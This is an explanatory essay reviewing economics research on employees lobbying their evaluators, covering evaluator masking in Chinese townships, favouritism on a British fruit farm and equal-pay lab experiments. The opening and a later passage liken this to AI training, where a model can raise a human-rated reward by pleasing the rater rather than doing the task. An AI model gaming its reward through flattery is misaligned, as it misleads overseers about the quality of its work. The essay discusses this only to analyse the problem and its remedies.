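# Rigid evaluation rules versus managerial discretion: the evidence from firms and its bearing on AI reward signals

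## Why firms limit their managers' judgement

Employers commonly ask supervisors to rate the people they manage, then use the ratings to decide pay, promotion and sometimes dismissal. This gives employees a reason to try to influence their supervisor as well as do their job. Organizational economists, who study how firms arrange authority and rewards, argue that many rules that look needlessly rigid (equal pay for unequal work, quotas for top ratings, promotion by length of service) exist partly to make influencing supervisors less rewarding.

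Developers of AI models face a related problem. They train a model on a reward signal, a number that measures how good its output was. Where that number depends on a person's opinion, a model can raise it by pleasing the person instead of doing the task well. Firms' findings about their own raters may be of some use here, though employees and trained models differ in ways that matter.

### Why supervisors judge instead of measuring

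Most work has no good numerical measure. In the survey *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, Gibbons (1996) distinguishes a worker's total contribution to the firm from the worker's measured performance. Total contribution includes the effects of a person's actions on colleagues and on the firm years later, and even well-informed insiders struggle to assess it. A contract that paid for it would also have to specify in advance how to measure it, so that a court could check. Firms therefore usually write a narrower measure into the contract, and people then work to raise that measure. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers earned a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady earnings growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, at some cost to the company.

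Firms rely on opinion even where figures are plentiful. Investment banks can measure much of what traders do each day, yet they pay a large part of traders' income as bonuses that superiors set by judgement. Public employers have less to measure. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) studies college graduates on two-year contracts in Chinese townships. The teachers among them often take art, music or the lowest grades, which have no school-wide exam, and the clerks do paperwork, village visits and whatever else a supervisor assigns. Their evaluation depends entirely on a supervisor's opinion, and a good evaluation can lead to a permanent post.

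Economists call a rating of this sort a subjective evaluation, and they call the evaluator's freedom to decide case by case discretion. Gibbons points out that discretion lets the evaluator take account of events that nobody foresaw at the start of the year. But it also lets a firm that has promised a bonus for good work save money by calling the work mediocre. In Gibbons's simple model, the firm honours its promise only if the profit it expects per period from keeping the employee is at least the interest rate times the bonus. At 10% interest, a bonus of 50 requires an expected profit of at least 5 a year.

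### Influence activity and what it costs

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1988) developed the theory of the employee's side of the problem. They start from the observation that a boss often needs information from people who have a stake in the boss's decision. Those people can slant the information, withhold some of it, or spend their time presenting it well. This is influence activity, or lobbying, which means putting effort into changing an evaluator's decision instead of into the organization's goals. Milgrom and Roberts treat lobbying as ordinary self-interest, and they grant that some of it benefits the organization.

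They also divide influence into productive and unproductive kinds, a distinction that de Janvry and colleagues adopt. Unproductive influence is "buttering up" the evaluator; VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a plain-language account of the Chinese study, gives personal favours and flattery as examples. Productive influence is extra work on the tasks that the evaluator sees or cares about. A clerk who finishes everything the evaluator assigned but lets the rest of the office's requests wait has worked hard all week. The firm loses only because the clerk's effort is badly divided among tasks, so productive influence is much harder to object to, or even to notice.

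Milgrom and Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), argue that managers with discretion cannot credibly promise to ignore lobbying. Suppose a firm announces that it will promote the most productive worker. When the post falls vacant, the productive work is already done, and the firm now does better by promoting whoever looks best qualified on training and credentials. Employees foresee this and polish their credentials at the expense of their current work. Executives also depend on these employees for information, so they cannot stop listening to them. The firm would gain by limiting its own discretion in advance.

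The chapter divides the resulting losses, called influence costs, into three parts. First, employees waste time lobbying and distort what they report. Second, managers make worse decisions because they rely on the distorted reports. The US Congress, for example, has to rely on the military for information about military budgets, and it cannot separate real concern for security from personal ambition and rivalry between the services. Third, the rules that the organization adopts to limit lobbying cause losses of their own. If a seniority rule puts a less able person in a key job, that loss is an influence cost even when nobody lobbies any more.

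Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals shows how large such losses can be. Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, bought Houston in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive insisted on "internal equity", meaning one standard of pay for everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its explorationists and 19% of its production people. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives misjudged what a pay cut would do, or that staff in other divisions wanted the same package and made the exception hard to keep. This is a single case, and other explanations would also fit.

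*Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) argues that an efficient organization limits managers' discretion above all where a decision makes some employees much better off at others' expense but otherwise matters little to the organization. Employment contracts usually do not compensate people for what happens to them after hiring, and changing jobs is costly, so an employee who gets a bad shift has good reason to fight over it. If three people each spend a day arguing over who gets August off, the firm loses three days of work and gains almost nothing from having chosen well, when a fixed rota would have been enough. Choosing who runs a factory is different, because a bad choice there can cost the firm more than any amount of lobbying. Pay and promotion matter a great deal to both the employees and the firm, so Milgrom's criterion does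 not settle those cases, and they are the ones that the evidence from firms mostly concerns.

### A worked model

A small model makes the trade-off exact by adding lobbying to the linear pay contract that Gibbons sets out for ordinary incentive pay. An employee chooses an amount of effort, e, and an amount of influence, i. The evaluator sees only their sum, the rating y = e + i. Pay is s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the incentive strength, or how much pay changes when the rating changes by one unit. Effort costs the employee e²/2 and influence costs i²/(2k), where k is the ease of influence, or how easily the employee can sway this evaluator.

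The employee chooses e and i to maximise s + b(e + i) − e²/2 − i²/(2k). A little more effort earns b per unit and costs e per unit, so the employee stops at e = b. A little more influence also earns b per unit but costs i/k, so the employee stops at i = kb. Raising the pay rate b therefore increases both, and the firm gets k units of influence for every unit of effort.

Only the effort has value to the firm, assumed to be 1 per unit. The salary transfers money between firm and employee, so it doesn't affect their total surplus, which is e − e²/2 − i²/(2k). Substituting the employee's choices gives b − b²/2 − kb²/2, which rises with b as long as 1 − b − kb is positive and peaks at b = 1/(1 + k).

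| Ease of influence (k) | Incentive strength (b) | Effort (e) | Influence (i) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

With k = 1 and full-strength pay (b = 1), the employee works as hard as they would without lobbying, but the surplus is zero because the output is worth 1, the effort costs 0.5 and the lobbying costs the other 0.5. Halving b halves the effort but raises the surplus to 0.25, the most the firm can get with this evaluator. If the firm then cuts k to 0.25 and leaves b at 0.5, the surplus rises to 0.34. To reach 0.40, the firm must also raise b to 0.8, which is worthwhile because the rating is now harder to sway.

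A firm can therefore pay less for a good rating (lower b), which always reduces effort somewhat, or make the rating harder to sway (lower k). In the richer setting of Milgrom and Roberts (1988), an efficient organization first changes who has access to decision makers and the criteria those decision makers apply. It uses direct financial incentives to steer people back to their work only as a last resort.

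In the model, the firm can work out that i = kb and lower the salary to match. Employees still court their managers, because anyone who stopped alone would look worse than the firm expects. But the correction works only if the firm knows k, which varies because some people are more charming than others. If two employees both face b = 0.5 and put in 0.5 of effort, the one with k = 1 gets a rating of 1.0 and the one with k = 0.25 gets 0.625.

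The formula b = 1/(1 + k) resembles one from the standard theory of incentive pay, where the best b is 1/(1 + rσ²c″). Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the result, and c″ is how quickly extra effort gets harder. Risk lowers the best b in that formula as lobbying does in this one, so weak incentives in a real firm are, on their own, poor evidence of a lobbying problem.

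### What the model leaves out

In the model, lowering k has no downside, but in practice it almost always does. The ways of making an evaluator harder to sway mostly involve making the evaluator listen less, and some of what employees say is true and useful. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, models this loss. Two managers disagree about the best decision, and one of them has the power to make it. Both see a shared signal about the facts, which the other manager can spend time slanting. That manager slants it more when the disagreement is larger, when they care more about the decision, and when the decision maker puts more weight on the signal. A closed-door policy shuts off the signal, which stops the slanting but leaves the decision maker with only what was known beforehand. This loses little if a lot was known, but if the situation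 was very uncertain, it can do more harm than the lobbying did.

Discretion can lose information too. An employee whose pay does not depend on what the boss decides has no reason to slant a report. In their 1990 chapter in Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts say that lifetime employment for key decision makers, small wage differences within an age group and promotion largely by seniority let Japanese firms consult employees widely without inviting too much politics. Promotion by seniority ignores information about who is best for the job, but the firm may get more honest information about everything else.

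The model also treats all influence as waste, which fits flattery fairly well but productive influence poorly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse the productive kind, though they do not call it influence. Their employee has several tasks and limited attention, so stronger pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even when there is a good objective measure of part of the job. In their leading example, teachers' pay, critics of bonuses for test scores feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught having passed test answers to students.

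The same argument applies when an evaluator replaces the test, because whatever the evaluator sees becomes the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that a firm can direct employees' attention without paying for it, by limiting the other things they can do. A firm can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands in working hours, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to selling. An office worker on a flat wage has no such incentive, so the employer restricts errands. Firms can use such rules in place of incentives when nobody can measure performance well enough to reward it.

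### Four rules, and why their effects are hard to see

Four rules recur in the research on firms. Pay compression gives employees similar or equal pay even when their performance differs. A forced distribution fixes the share of employees who must receive each rating. A calibration committee is a group of managers who review, and can change, the ratings that direct supervisors give. A seniority rule bases pay, promotion or layoffs on length of service.

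In the model, pay compression lowers b, and a seniority rule sets b to zero for whatever it covers. A calibration committee is meant to change k, since an employee who has charmed one supervisor still faces the others on the committee. A forced distribution fits the model less well. It stops a lenient supervisor from giving everyone the top mark, but each employee still gains from being one of the few who get it, perhaps more than before.

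Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how it affects lobbying (i in the model), effort (e) and information, which has no symbol in the model. Information covers how well ratings still distinguish good work from bad and whether the firm uses what it knows. A rule can easily improve one of these outcomes and damage another, and a study that measures only effort will miss that.

Lobbying is the hardest of the three to observe, and De Janvry and colleagues explain why. Employees who court the boss hide it because their colleagues would think badly of them. Even when a favour or an evening of extra work is visible, an outsider cannot tell whether the motive was lobbying, friendliness or diligence. And to measure how lobbying affects performance, a researcher who could count the favours would also need some employees to lobby more than others for reasons unrelated to their work. The study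 got around these problems by randomizing whether an employee knew which supervisor would do the rating. By the researchers' account, it was the first rigorous test of a theory that was then more than thirty years old.

In Powell's model, the firms that adopt rigid practices are those with the worst internal disagreements, and they would perform worse than other firms even without the rules. Surveys find that firms with poor management practices perform worse. If Powell is right, part of that gap reflects the disagreements that led firms to adopt the rules, and abolishing the rules would make those firms perform worse still. He allows that some managers may be mistaken or unaware of better practices, in which case abolishing the rules would help. A simple comparison of firms with and without a rule cannot distinguish between these two cases.

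## How much employees court their evaluators, and what hiding the evaluator does

Lobbying leaves few direct traces, so de Janvry and colleagues looked for it in the scores that supervisors gave. Their experiment relied on an unusual feature of Chinese government offices, which each have two leaders of the same official rank, a party leader and an administrative leader. A junior employee takes assignments from both, but only one rates the employee, and under the usual system the employee learns at the outset which one. About 40% of the graduates in these junior jobs eventually get the permanent post that a good rating can bring. The researchers' examples of courting the evaluator range from making tea and collecting the evaluator's children from school to paying a bribe.

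### The experiment

In September 2017 the researchers enrolled all 3,785 graduates whom two provinces employed under the programme, spread over 788 townships. One of each graduate's two supervisors was chosen at random as the evaluator. Two thirds of the employees received a government-stamped letter naming the evaluator. The remaining third were told by letter that a draw at the end of the cycle would decide between the two supervisors. Their evaluator was masked, meaning that they would not learn the evaluator's identity until the cycle was over. The researchers did not tell supervisors or colleagues who the evaluator was.

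In June 2018 both supervisors scored the employee from 1 to 7, although only the evaluator's score counted. Up to five colleagues from the same office also gave anonymous scores. Most of these colleagues had permanent posts, so they were not competing with the employee. Most employees did not expect their colleagues to score them.

### Why the gap between two scores measures lobbying

Because the evaluators were chosen at random, they should on average be no more generous than the other supervisors and no fonder of the employee. Without lobbying, the two groups' average scores should therefore match. An employee who knows whose opinion counts can raise that supervisor's score above the other's by doing that supervisor's tasks first or by flattery. Hiding the evaluator's identity should remove this gap, because the employee then has no reason to favour either supervisor.

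The gap misses lobbying that pleases both supervisors equally, because that raises both scores. It also measures only how much lobbying changed the scores, so it would be close to zero for an employee who spent many hours courting a supervisor who barely noticed.

Something other than lobbying could also explain the gap. Employees were free to tell their evaluator about the role, and an evaluator who knew might have paid closer attention or scored more kindly. When the researchers asked the supervisors of employees who had received a name, about two thirds (65.5%) said they had not known their role until after they had scored the employees. The gap was almost the same whether or not the supervisors knew. Evaluators also set no more tasks than the other supervisors and were no more familiar with the employee's work.

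### What employees did when they knew their evaluator

Among employees who knew which supervisor was the evaluator, making a given supervisor the evaluator raised that supervisor's score relative to the other's by 0.311 points. The researchers express this as an evaluator's edge of 0.24 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely the gap between the two scores varies across employees. Because the 0.311 measures the change from trailing the other supervisor to leading, the evaluator's average lead is about half of it, or 0.16 points. Among employees who did not know which supervisor was the evaluator, the estimate corresponding to the 0.311 was −0.097, statistically indistinguishable from zero. VoxDev's account, which follows an earlier version of the analysis, gives the evaluator's lead as 0.22 points where the employee knew and 0.02 where the employee did not.

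The evidence is weaker on another measure, how often a supervisor gave the strictly higher of the two scores. A supervisor was 7.5 percentage points more likely to do so when the employee knew that this supervisor was the evaluator, compared with 2.4 points under masking. The difference could easily be due to chance.

A lead of 0.16 to 0.22 points on a seven-point scale is small, and it probably did little for an employee's chance of promotion. De Janvry and colleagues found that each extra point from the evaluator went with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the chance of a permanent post. At that rate, the lead would add between one and two percentage points to a chance that averaged 45%. The other supervisor's score made no detectable difference to promotion, which explains why employees concentrated on the evaluator.

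Employees did much of their courting through their work. Those who knew their evaluator reported that the share of their tasks coming from that supervisor was about 3 percentage points higher, and they were 7 points more likely to name one of that supervisor's assignments as their most important task. They also reported improving more in the parts of the job that the evaluator cared about. Employees with a masked evaluator showed none of these patterns. The supervisors' accounts suggest that evaluators had not assigned more work, so the employees had probably changed their priorities themselves.

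Colleagues could sometimes tell which supervisor an employee was courting. According to VoxDev, the researchers asked colleagues to guess which supervisor would be more positive about the employee. When the employee knew who the evaluator was, colleagues named the evaluator 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In Chinese officialdom, people from the same home county often favour one another. An evaluator from the employee's county gave scores 0.189 points higher when the employee knew who the evaluator was. The advantage disappeared when the evaluator's identity was hidden (the estimate was −0.067). These evaluators still knew where the employee came from, so fondness for people from home should still have raised the score. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that the advantage came mainly from employees, who found it easier to court someone from home. Sharing a gender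 or a level of education with the evaluator had no comparable effect.

The evidence on flattery and personal favours is much thinner, because the researchers could not observe either. Instead, they asked employees to name the hardest part of the job. About 15% chose their personal relationship with their supervisors, and masking the evaluator lowered that share by 3 percentage points. It did not change the share who chose relations with colleagues. Employees with a masked evaluator were also slightly more likely to believe that hard work pays off. The researchers call this evidence indirect and take no firm position on how common unproductive lobbying was. Employees might find supervisors easier to deal with for other reasons, such as finding two equally important bosses less intimidating than one who decides everything.

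### What hiding the evaluator changed

The table gives the estimated effects of masking. The standard error measures the uncertainty of each estimate, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of masking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' score (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.217 | 0.035 |
| Evaluator's score (1 to 7) | 5.19 | +0.049 | 0.055 |
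| Other supervisor's score (1 to 7) | 5.11 | +0.215 | 0.059 |
| Monthly pay (yuan) | 2,104 | +49 | 22 |
| Chance of a permanent post | 45% | +1.4 points | 2.4 points |

Employees who did not know who their evaluator was got clearly higher scores from their colleagues. The difference was about as large as the gap in colleagues' scores between graduates of four-year colleges and graduates of three-year community colleges. Colleagues scored everyone generously. On average, 71% of an employee's colleagues placed that employee in the top 10% of the organization. This makes the level of the scores hard to believe, but it matters less for the comparison, since colleagues in both groups had the same reasons to be generous.

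Pay is the only outcome in the table that does not depend on an opinion or on the promotion decision. Basic salary is the same for everyone of the same type and year in a county, so the extra 49 yuan a month (2.3%) must come from bonuses, which depend on things like attendance and overtime. Among nurses, the extra pay was about 115 yuan (6.2%), equivalent to nearly six more night shifts a month at roughly 20 yuan each. But that comparison included only 193 nurses, and the estimate is less than twice its standard error. These bonuses also reward hours more than quality.

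The score the evaluator gave did not fall when employees stopped courting that supervisor in particular. The researchers attribute this to better work on shared tasks, which made up for the lost attention. The other supervisor's score rose, because that supervisor also gained from the shared work and had never received much attention to lose. Employees as a group did better work at almost no cost to the employer, but their chances of promotion did not improve, since only the evaluator's score counts towards a permanent post.

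Masking may have made the ratings more informative as well as improving the work. The two supervisors' scores for the same employee differed by 0.90 points on average, and masking narrowed that difference by 0.10. One would expect closer agreement if the scores depended more on work that both supervisors saw. This doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate, because two supervisors can agree and both be wrong.

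The experiment lost 929 of its 3,785 employees, or 24.5%, between the first survey and the last. Most of these losses (14.9% of the sample) occurred because the employee or supervisor moved to another post, which broke the pairing that the experiment depended on. Another 7.4% of the sample left after passing a civil service exam or winning a place at graduate school. Employees with a masked evaluator were no more likely to drop out than the others, and the kinds of people who left were similar in both groups. When the researchers recalculated the main results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, most estimates held up, although those for pay became less certain.

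Some supervisors did not answer the final survey, and both supervisors' scores exist for only 1,940 employees, about half of the original number. Masking did not affect whether supervisors answered, so the comparison between groups is probably still valid, but it applies only to employees who kept the same two supervisors for the whole cycle.

The researchers' model does not fully fit their evidence. It assumes that employees divide a fixed amount of time between shared work, tasks for one supervisor, and flattery. An hour of either kind of work is worth the same to the office, and flattery is worth nothing, so hiding the evaluator can raise output only by reducing flattery. But flattery is the part of lobbying that the researchers could not observe, and their best evidence concerns employees who did one supervisor's work first. The model would fit better if shared work were worth more to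 the office than tasks for one supervisor. Moving effort back to shared work would then raise output even if nobody had been flattering a supervisor.

### Why masking works, and when it should fail

Masking leaves discretion intact, because the evaluator's own judgment still decides the case. In the earlier model, masking lowers k for anyone who courts a single supervisor but does not lower b for work that both supervisors value.

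In a small example based on the researchers' model, an hour spent pleasing one supervisor raises the score that supervisor gives by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged, while an hour of shared work raises both scores by 0.8. An employee who knows which supervisor will be the evaluator therefore gains more from courting that supervisor than from working. If each supervisor has a 50% chance of being the evaluator, an hour of courting adds only 0.5 on average, while an hour of work still adds 0.8. In the full model, each activity gets harder as the employee does more of it, so hiding the evaluator moves only some of the employee's hours from courting to work.

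By the same arithmetic, masking should fail when one piece of flattery pleases both supervisors, because it raises both scores by 1 and hiding the evaluator doesn't reduce its value. For example, if both managers like employees to praise the office's latest campaign, both will reward an employee who does. Masking therefore works against courting that depends on one person's tastes or tasks, and the same limit would apply to graders drawn at random in AI training. De Janvry et al. considered whether their employees had begun to court both supervisors, but rejected this because colleagues' scores and bonuses also rose, and neither supervisor controlled those. This argument is reasonable for their townships, but we can infer little from it about offices where the two bosses think alike.

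Masking should also fail if employees can guess the evaluator. In the example, courting is worthwhile whenever the employee is more than 80% sure whose opinion will count. In the experiment, the letters said the evaluator would be drawn at the end of the cycle, so there was no earlier decision to leak. An organization that chose the evaluator in January and didn't announce it would have to rely on every supervisor to keep the secret all year. If it always chose the more senior of the two supervisors, employees would soon work that out.

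The experiment ran for a single cycle of about nine months, which gave employees little time to find ways around the new rule. Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger found that Nigerian public bodies with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer projects, and that the link was stronger where officials had more experience. De Janvry and colleagues point out that this would fit officials learning to lobby over time. The Nigerian finding gives some reason to expect that employees would look for ways around the rule, but it is only a correlation, and bodies with the worst problems may also monitor their staff the most.

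Masking loses nothing when both supervisors know the employee's work about equally well, but if one sees much more of it, a random draw will give half of the decisions to the worse judge. The researchers accept that an organization might gain nothing from masking if it can identify the better judge and commit to using that person. The choice would then depend on whether better information is worth more than less lobbying.

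Averaging both supervisors' scores would give employees much the same incentive as a draw, since an hour spent on one supervisor would again earn half as much. The provinces avoided collecting two official ratings because a sharp disagreement between the leaders could cause political or legal trouble, and a draw needs only one. Giving two people a say may be simpler elsewhere. In a study of a Chinese newspaper, Yanhui Wu found that reporters did better work when both mid-level and top editors made editorial decisions.

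### Favouritism in company records

In the townships, the evaluator was chosen at random and was easy to keep anonymous. In most firms, an employee's main evaluator is a manager who works nearby. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2023), in *The Old Boys' Club*, used personnel records and surveys from a large financial institution. Managers rotated between teams, so which manager an employee got was close to random. Employees who had more face-to-face contact with their managers were promoted at a higher rate. Cullen and Perez-Truglia estimate that this could explain a third of the gender gap in promotions at the firm, because men with male managers gained from it.

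UCLA Anderson Review reports in a research brief that the gap in promotion rates between men and women opened only after the first year, which fits the idea that people need time to build a relationship. The Chinese experiment ended after about nine months, so it may have missed any further effect of a longer friendship.

This is harder to call lobbying. People take coffee breaks with their boss because they enjoy it, and an employee who talks about football may have no thought of promotion. More contact may also help a manager judge how well the employee works. The firm would then have partly good reasons for promoting better-known people, but it would still overlook equally good people whom the manager knew less well. Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggest that firms involve several managers in promotions, standardize the requirements, and offer social activities that suit both sexes.

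Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, changed the managers' incentives but not the employees'. They studied a British fruit farm in the 2003 season, where pickers and managers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on site. The farm paid pickers by the kilo, so their pay didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but managers could still affect it. Each manager looked after about twenty pickers, decided who got the rows with the most fruit, and chose whose full crates to replace first. In an earlier version of the study, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2006) calculate that a picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a new crate loses about 8% of output.

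The researchers counted a picker and a manager as connected if they shared a nationality, lived within five caravans of each other, or had arrived at about the same time, rather than asking who was friends with whom. A senior employee assigned people to fields each day according to the work to be done, so the same picker worked under a connected manager on some days and not on others. By comparing each picker's performance across those days, the researchers could rule out the possibility that good pickers made more friends.

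Managers earned a fixed wage for the first half of the season. On 27 June the farm added a bonus based on the average output of the pickers on the field. The bonus was worth about 25% of managers' hourly pay on days when they earned it, and the farm withheld it if the share of damaged or wrongly graded fruit rose too far. While managers earned only the fixed wage, pickers were 9.5% more productive under a connected manager and earned correspondingly more. This advantage disappeared once the bonus was in place. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, puts the advantage under the fixed wage at 9% for the published version.

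The favours left other pickers with less help. A manager busy with one picker's crates cannot attend to another's, and Bandiera and colleagues found that a connection helped a picker more when fewer of the others on the field had one. Managers on a fixed wage helped connected pickers regardless of ability, but after the bonus was introduced they turned to the ablest pickers, connected or not. Able pickers without connections gained most from the change, and weak pickers with connections lost. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, more connections between managers and pickers lowered the farm's average productivity under fixed wages and had no effect under bonuses.

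The evidence comes from ten managers on one farm, who all switched to the bonus on the same day. Because no managers stayed on fixed wages for comparison, some other midseason change could have caused the result. But the researchers found that the farm kept assigning pickers to fields in the same way and that the effect of connections stopped at the switch instead of fading over the summer, so the bonus is the most likely cause.

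The farm's records also can't show who started the favouritism. In Bandiera and colleagues' theory, a manager may help a connected picker out of fondness or in return for a kickback, and the two look the same in the output figures. The bonus would work against either motive, because a manager who gives a connected picker the best row now loses money if someone else would have picked it faster.

Such a bonus has side effects. In a companion study of the same farm, the researchers estimated that average productivity rose by 21% after the managers' bonus began, the Innovation Growth Lab reports. Part of the increase came from managers employing the least able pickers less often and firing them more readily, and earnings became more unequal. The remedy also requires a measure of the whole team's output that managers cannot easily manipulate, such as the weight of fruit picked, and a township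 office has no comparable measure.

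## Equal pay and pay compression

Hiding the evaluator, or paying the evaluator for the team's output, doesn't reduce what an employee can gain from the supervisor's favor. Equal pay does, because courting the supervisor brings no extra money if everyone on a team earns the same. In their 1992 book on the economics of organizations, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts recommended equalizing rewards, or at least capping the differences, to limit the fight over them. They also noted that pay gaps motivate people to work and show who is doing well, so a firm that closes the gaps loses some of that motivation and information.

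Paying everyone the same flat wage removes the direct reward for producing more, while paying everyone an equal share of the team's output leaves a little of it. If three workers split 60% of the team's output, each gets 20 cents of every extra dollar that any of them produces. With thirty workers, each would get 2 cents.

### A laboratory test

Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, tested the trade-off with 248 students at a large American university. The students were divided into 62 organizations of one manager and three workers, who stayed together for five ten-minute periods. In a deliberately tedious task, participants added up grids of 36 small numbers without pen or calculator, and could switch to browsing the internet whenever they liked. Each correct grid added 60 cents to the organization's output, and each wrong answer subtracted 30 cents.

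The manager always kept 40% of the output. In half of the organizations, each worker received 20%. In the other half, the manager divided the remaining 60% among the workers at will and could check each worker's output on a screen at any time. Because managers had a stake in total output, much like the fruit farm managers after their bonus began, they had little reason to play favourites.

In about half of the organizations of each type, the workers also had a button that raised the output figure on the manager's screen by any amount the worker chose. Pressing it froze the worker's screen for 30 seconds, about half the time a correct grid took, and added nothing to real output. At the end of the period the manager learned the organization's true total and could tell that somebody had inflated a figure, but usually not who. However, true output always came in multiples of 30 cents, so a worker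 who added 50 cents was easy to spot.

| | Manager divides the pay | Equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Workers inflating in a given period | 55.0% | 35.8% |
| Output per period without the button | $18.62 | $16.34 |
| Output per period with the button | $16.25 | $17.64 |

Under discretionary pay, 68.2% of the inflated output figures that workers reported were off by no more than two grids. Corgnet and colleagues estimate that a worker who exaggerated by one or two grids received a share of the workers' pay about 3.9 percentage points larger than the worker's real output would explain. That is roughly 38 cents a period, when the average worker earned $3.25. Workers who claimed three or more extra grids had no detectable gain. Because workers chose whether to lie, some other difference between liars and the rest may account for part of the gain.

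The button cut output under discretionary pay by 12.7%, from $18.62 to $16.25, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With the button, equal pay led discretionary pay by $1.39, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.194, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two schemes were equally good). There is stronger evidence that the button changed the schemes' relative standing, since equal pay trailed by $2.28 without it and led by $1.39 with it (p = 0.032 for the change). One sentence in the paper swaps the two signs, but the group averages and regressions both match the table.

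So the experiment gives good evidence that lobbying erodes the advantage of discretionary pay, and weaker evidence that equal pay then does better. The organizations on equal pay produced $1.30 more with the button than without it, although the button could only waste their time. About half of that difference disappears when the researchers adjust for the participants' skill at adding. But with only 15 or 16 organizations in each group, chance differences seem to be nearly as large as equal pay's apparent advantage.

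Equal pay probably also reduces effort more in firms than it did in the laboratory. According to the later version of the study, each extra dollar of output raised a worker's pay by 58 cents under discretionary pay without the button, so a correct grid earned the worker about 35 cents. Under equal pay it earned 12 cents. The reward for a grid was two thirds lower under equal pay, but output was only 12% lower. The students were in the laboratory for an hour and a half with few better things to do, and they spent only about 2% of their time on the internet. Employees who expected to work on the same terms for forty years might reduce their effort more.

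### The same button without a manager

The journal version of *On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2019) adds an experiment with no manager. In 56 organizations of four workers, a computer paid each worker either a quarter of the output or a share proportional to the output they claimed, without checking the claims. In a given period, 92.9% of workers inflated their claims when pay depended on them, compared with 33.3% under equal pay. When workers could inflate their claims, organizations with equal pay produced 28.7% more (p = 0.003). When they could not, organizations that paid by output produced slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

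Equal pay therefore succeeds most clearly where a formula rewards a number that nobody checks. Managers who could look at the screen and decide for themselves already discouraged the larger lies, so there was less lying for equal pay to prevent. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because they differ in other ways. For example, the workers without a manager could add only a fixed 40 cents at a time.

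In the experiment without a manager, output fell by 26.3% when workers were paid on claims they could inflate. Corgnet and colleagues estimate that workers spent 13.8% of their time in front of frozen screens, which would explain about half of the fall, and attribute the rest to weaker incentives. But they also report that workers pressed the button 5.5 times in an average period. At 30 seconds a press, that is 165 of 600 seconds, or 27.5%, enough to account for the whole fall. If the count of presses is right, lost time caused the fall, and the experiment shows little sign that workers also made less effort.

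The researchers had tested these participants some months earlier, so they could see which kinds of workers lied most. These were spiteful workers, who had been willing to leave others worse off in an earlier task, and workers who scored high on a test of reflective thinking. Reflective workers produced more than others when the button was missing and less when it was there. Employers who hire for careful thinking may therefore be hiring the people quickest to see what the evaluation rewards.

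Pressing a button that falsifies output is more like padding a timesheet than flattering a manager, and the journal version mainly uses the term "performance manipulation" where the 2015 paper used "influence activities". The researchers cite an experiment by Robin and colleagues (2014) as a closer example of flattery. In that experiment, managers set pay after seeing both a worker's output and the worker's opinions on matters unrelated to the job. Workers raised their pay by expressing opinions similar to the manager's.

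### Managers who stopped trusting the figures

Workers who never used the button also lost out, because managers began to discount everybody's figures. Without the button, managers who used the monitoring screen gave a worker about 0.57 percentage points more of the workers' pay for each extra percentage point of the team's visible output. With the button, they gave about 0.25. Pay would have tracked real output less closely even if managers had trusted the figures, because workers had falsified some of them. But pay also tracked the figures on the screen less closely, and this must have come from the managers' own choices. The estimate is less certain when Corgnet and colleagues include the managers who never looked at a worker's figures.

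An extra dollar of real output raised a worker's pay by 58 cents without the button and 39 cents with it. Weak incentives in a firm may therefore be a sign that managers have already adapted to lobbying.

Managers rarely equalized pay completely, although they could do so every period. They split the money evenly in 22.5% of cases with the button and 18.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that managers may value the power to decide for its own sake, or may believe that workers want some recognition of individual output. As with promotions, the limit on discretion has to be in place beforehand, because a manager who decides on equal pay only at the end of a period has done nothing to discourage workers from lying during it.

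### Why workers lobbied for nothing

Under equal pay, workers gained no money by pressing the button, and a worker who lost 30 seconds of work also lost a fifth of what that work would have earned. Over a third of workers still pressed it in a given period. In 2015 the researchers suggested that status was the reason. People may want the manager to think well of them even if it brings no money, and an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) had found that people on a flat wage paid to improve their rank. The researchers doubted that curiosity was the reason, because the lying did not fade over the five periods and workers kept to the same small, careful amounts as under discretionary pay.

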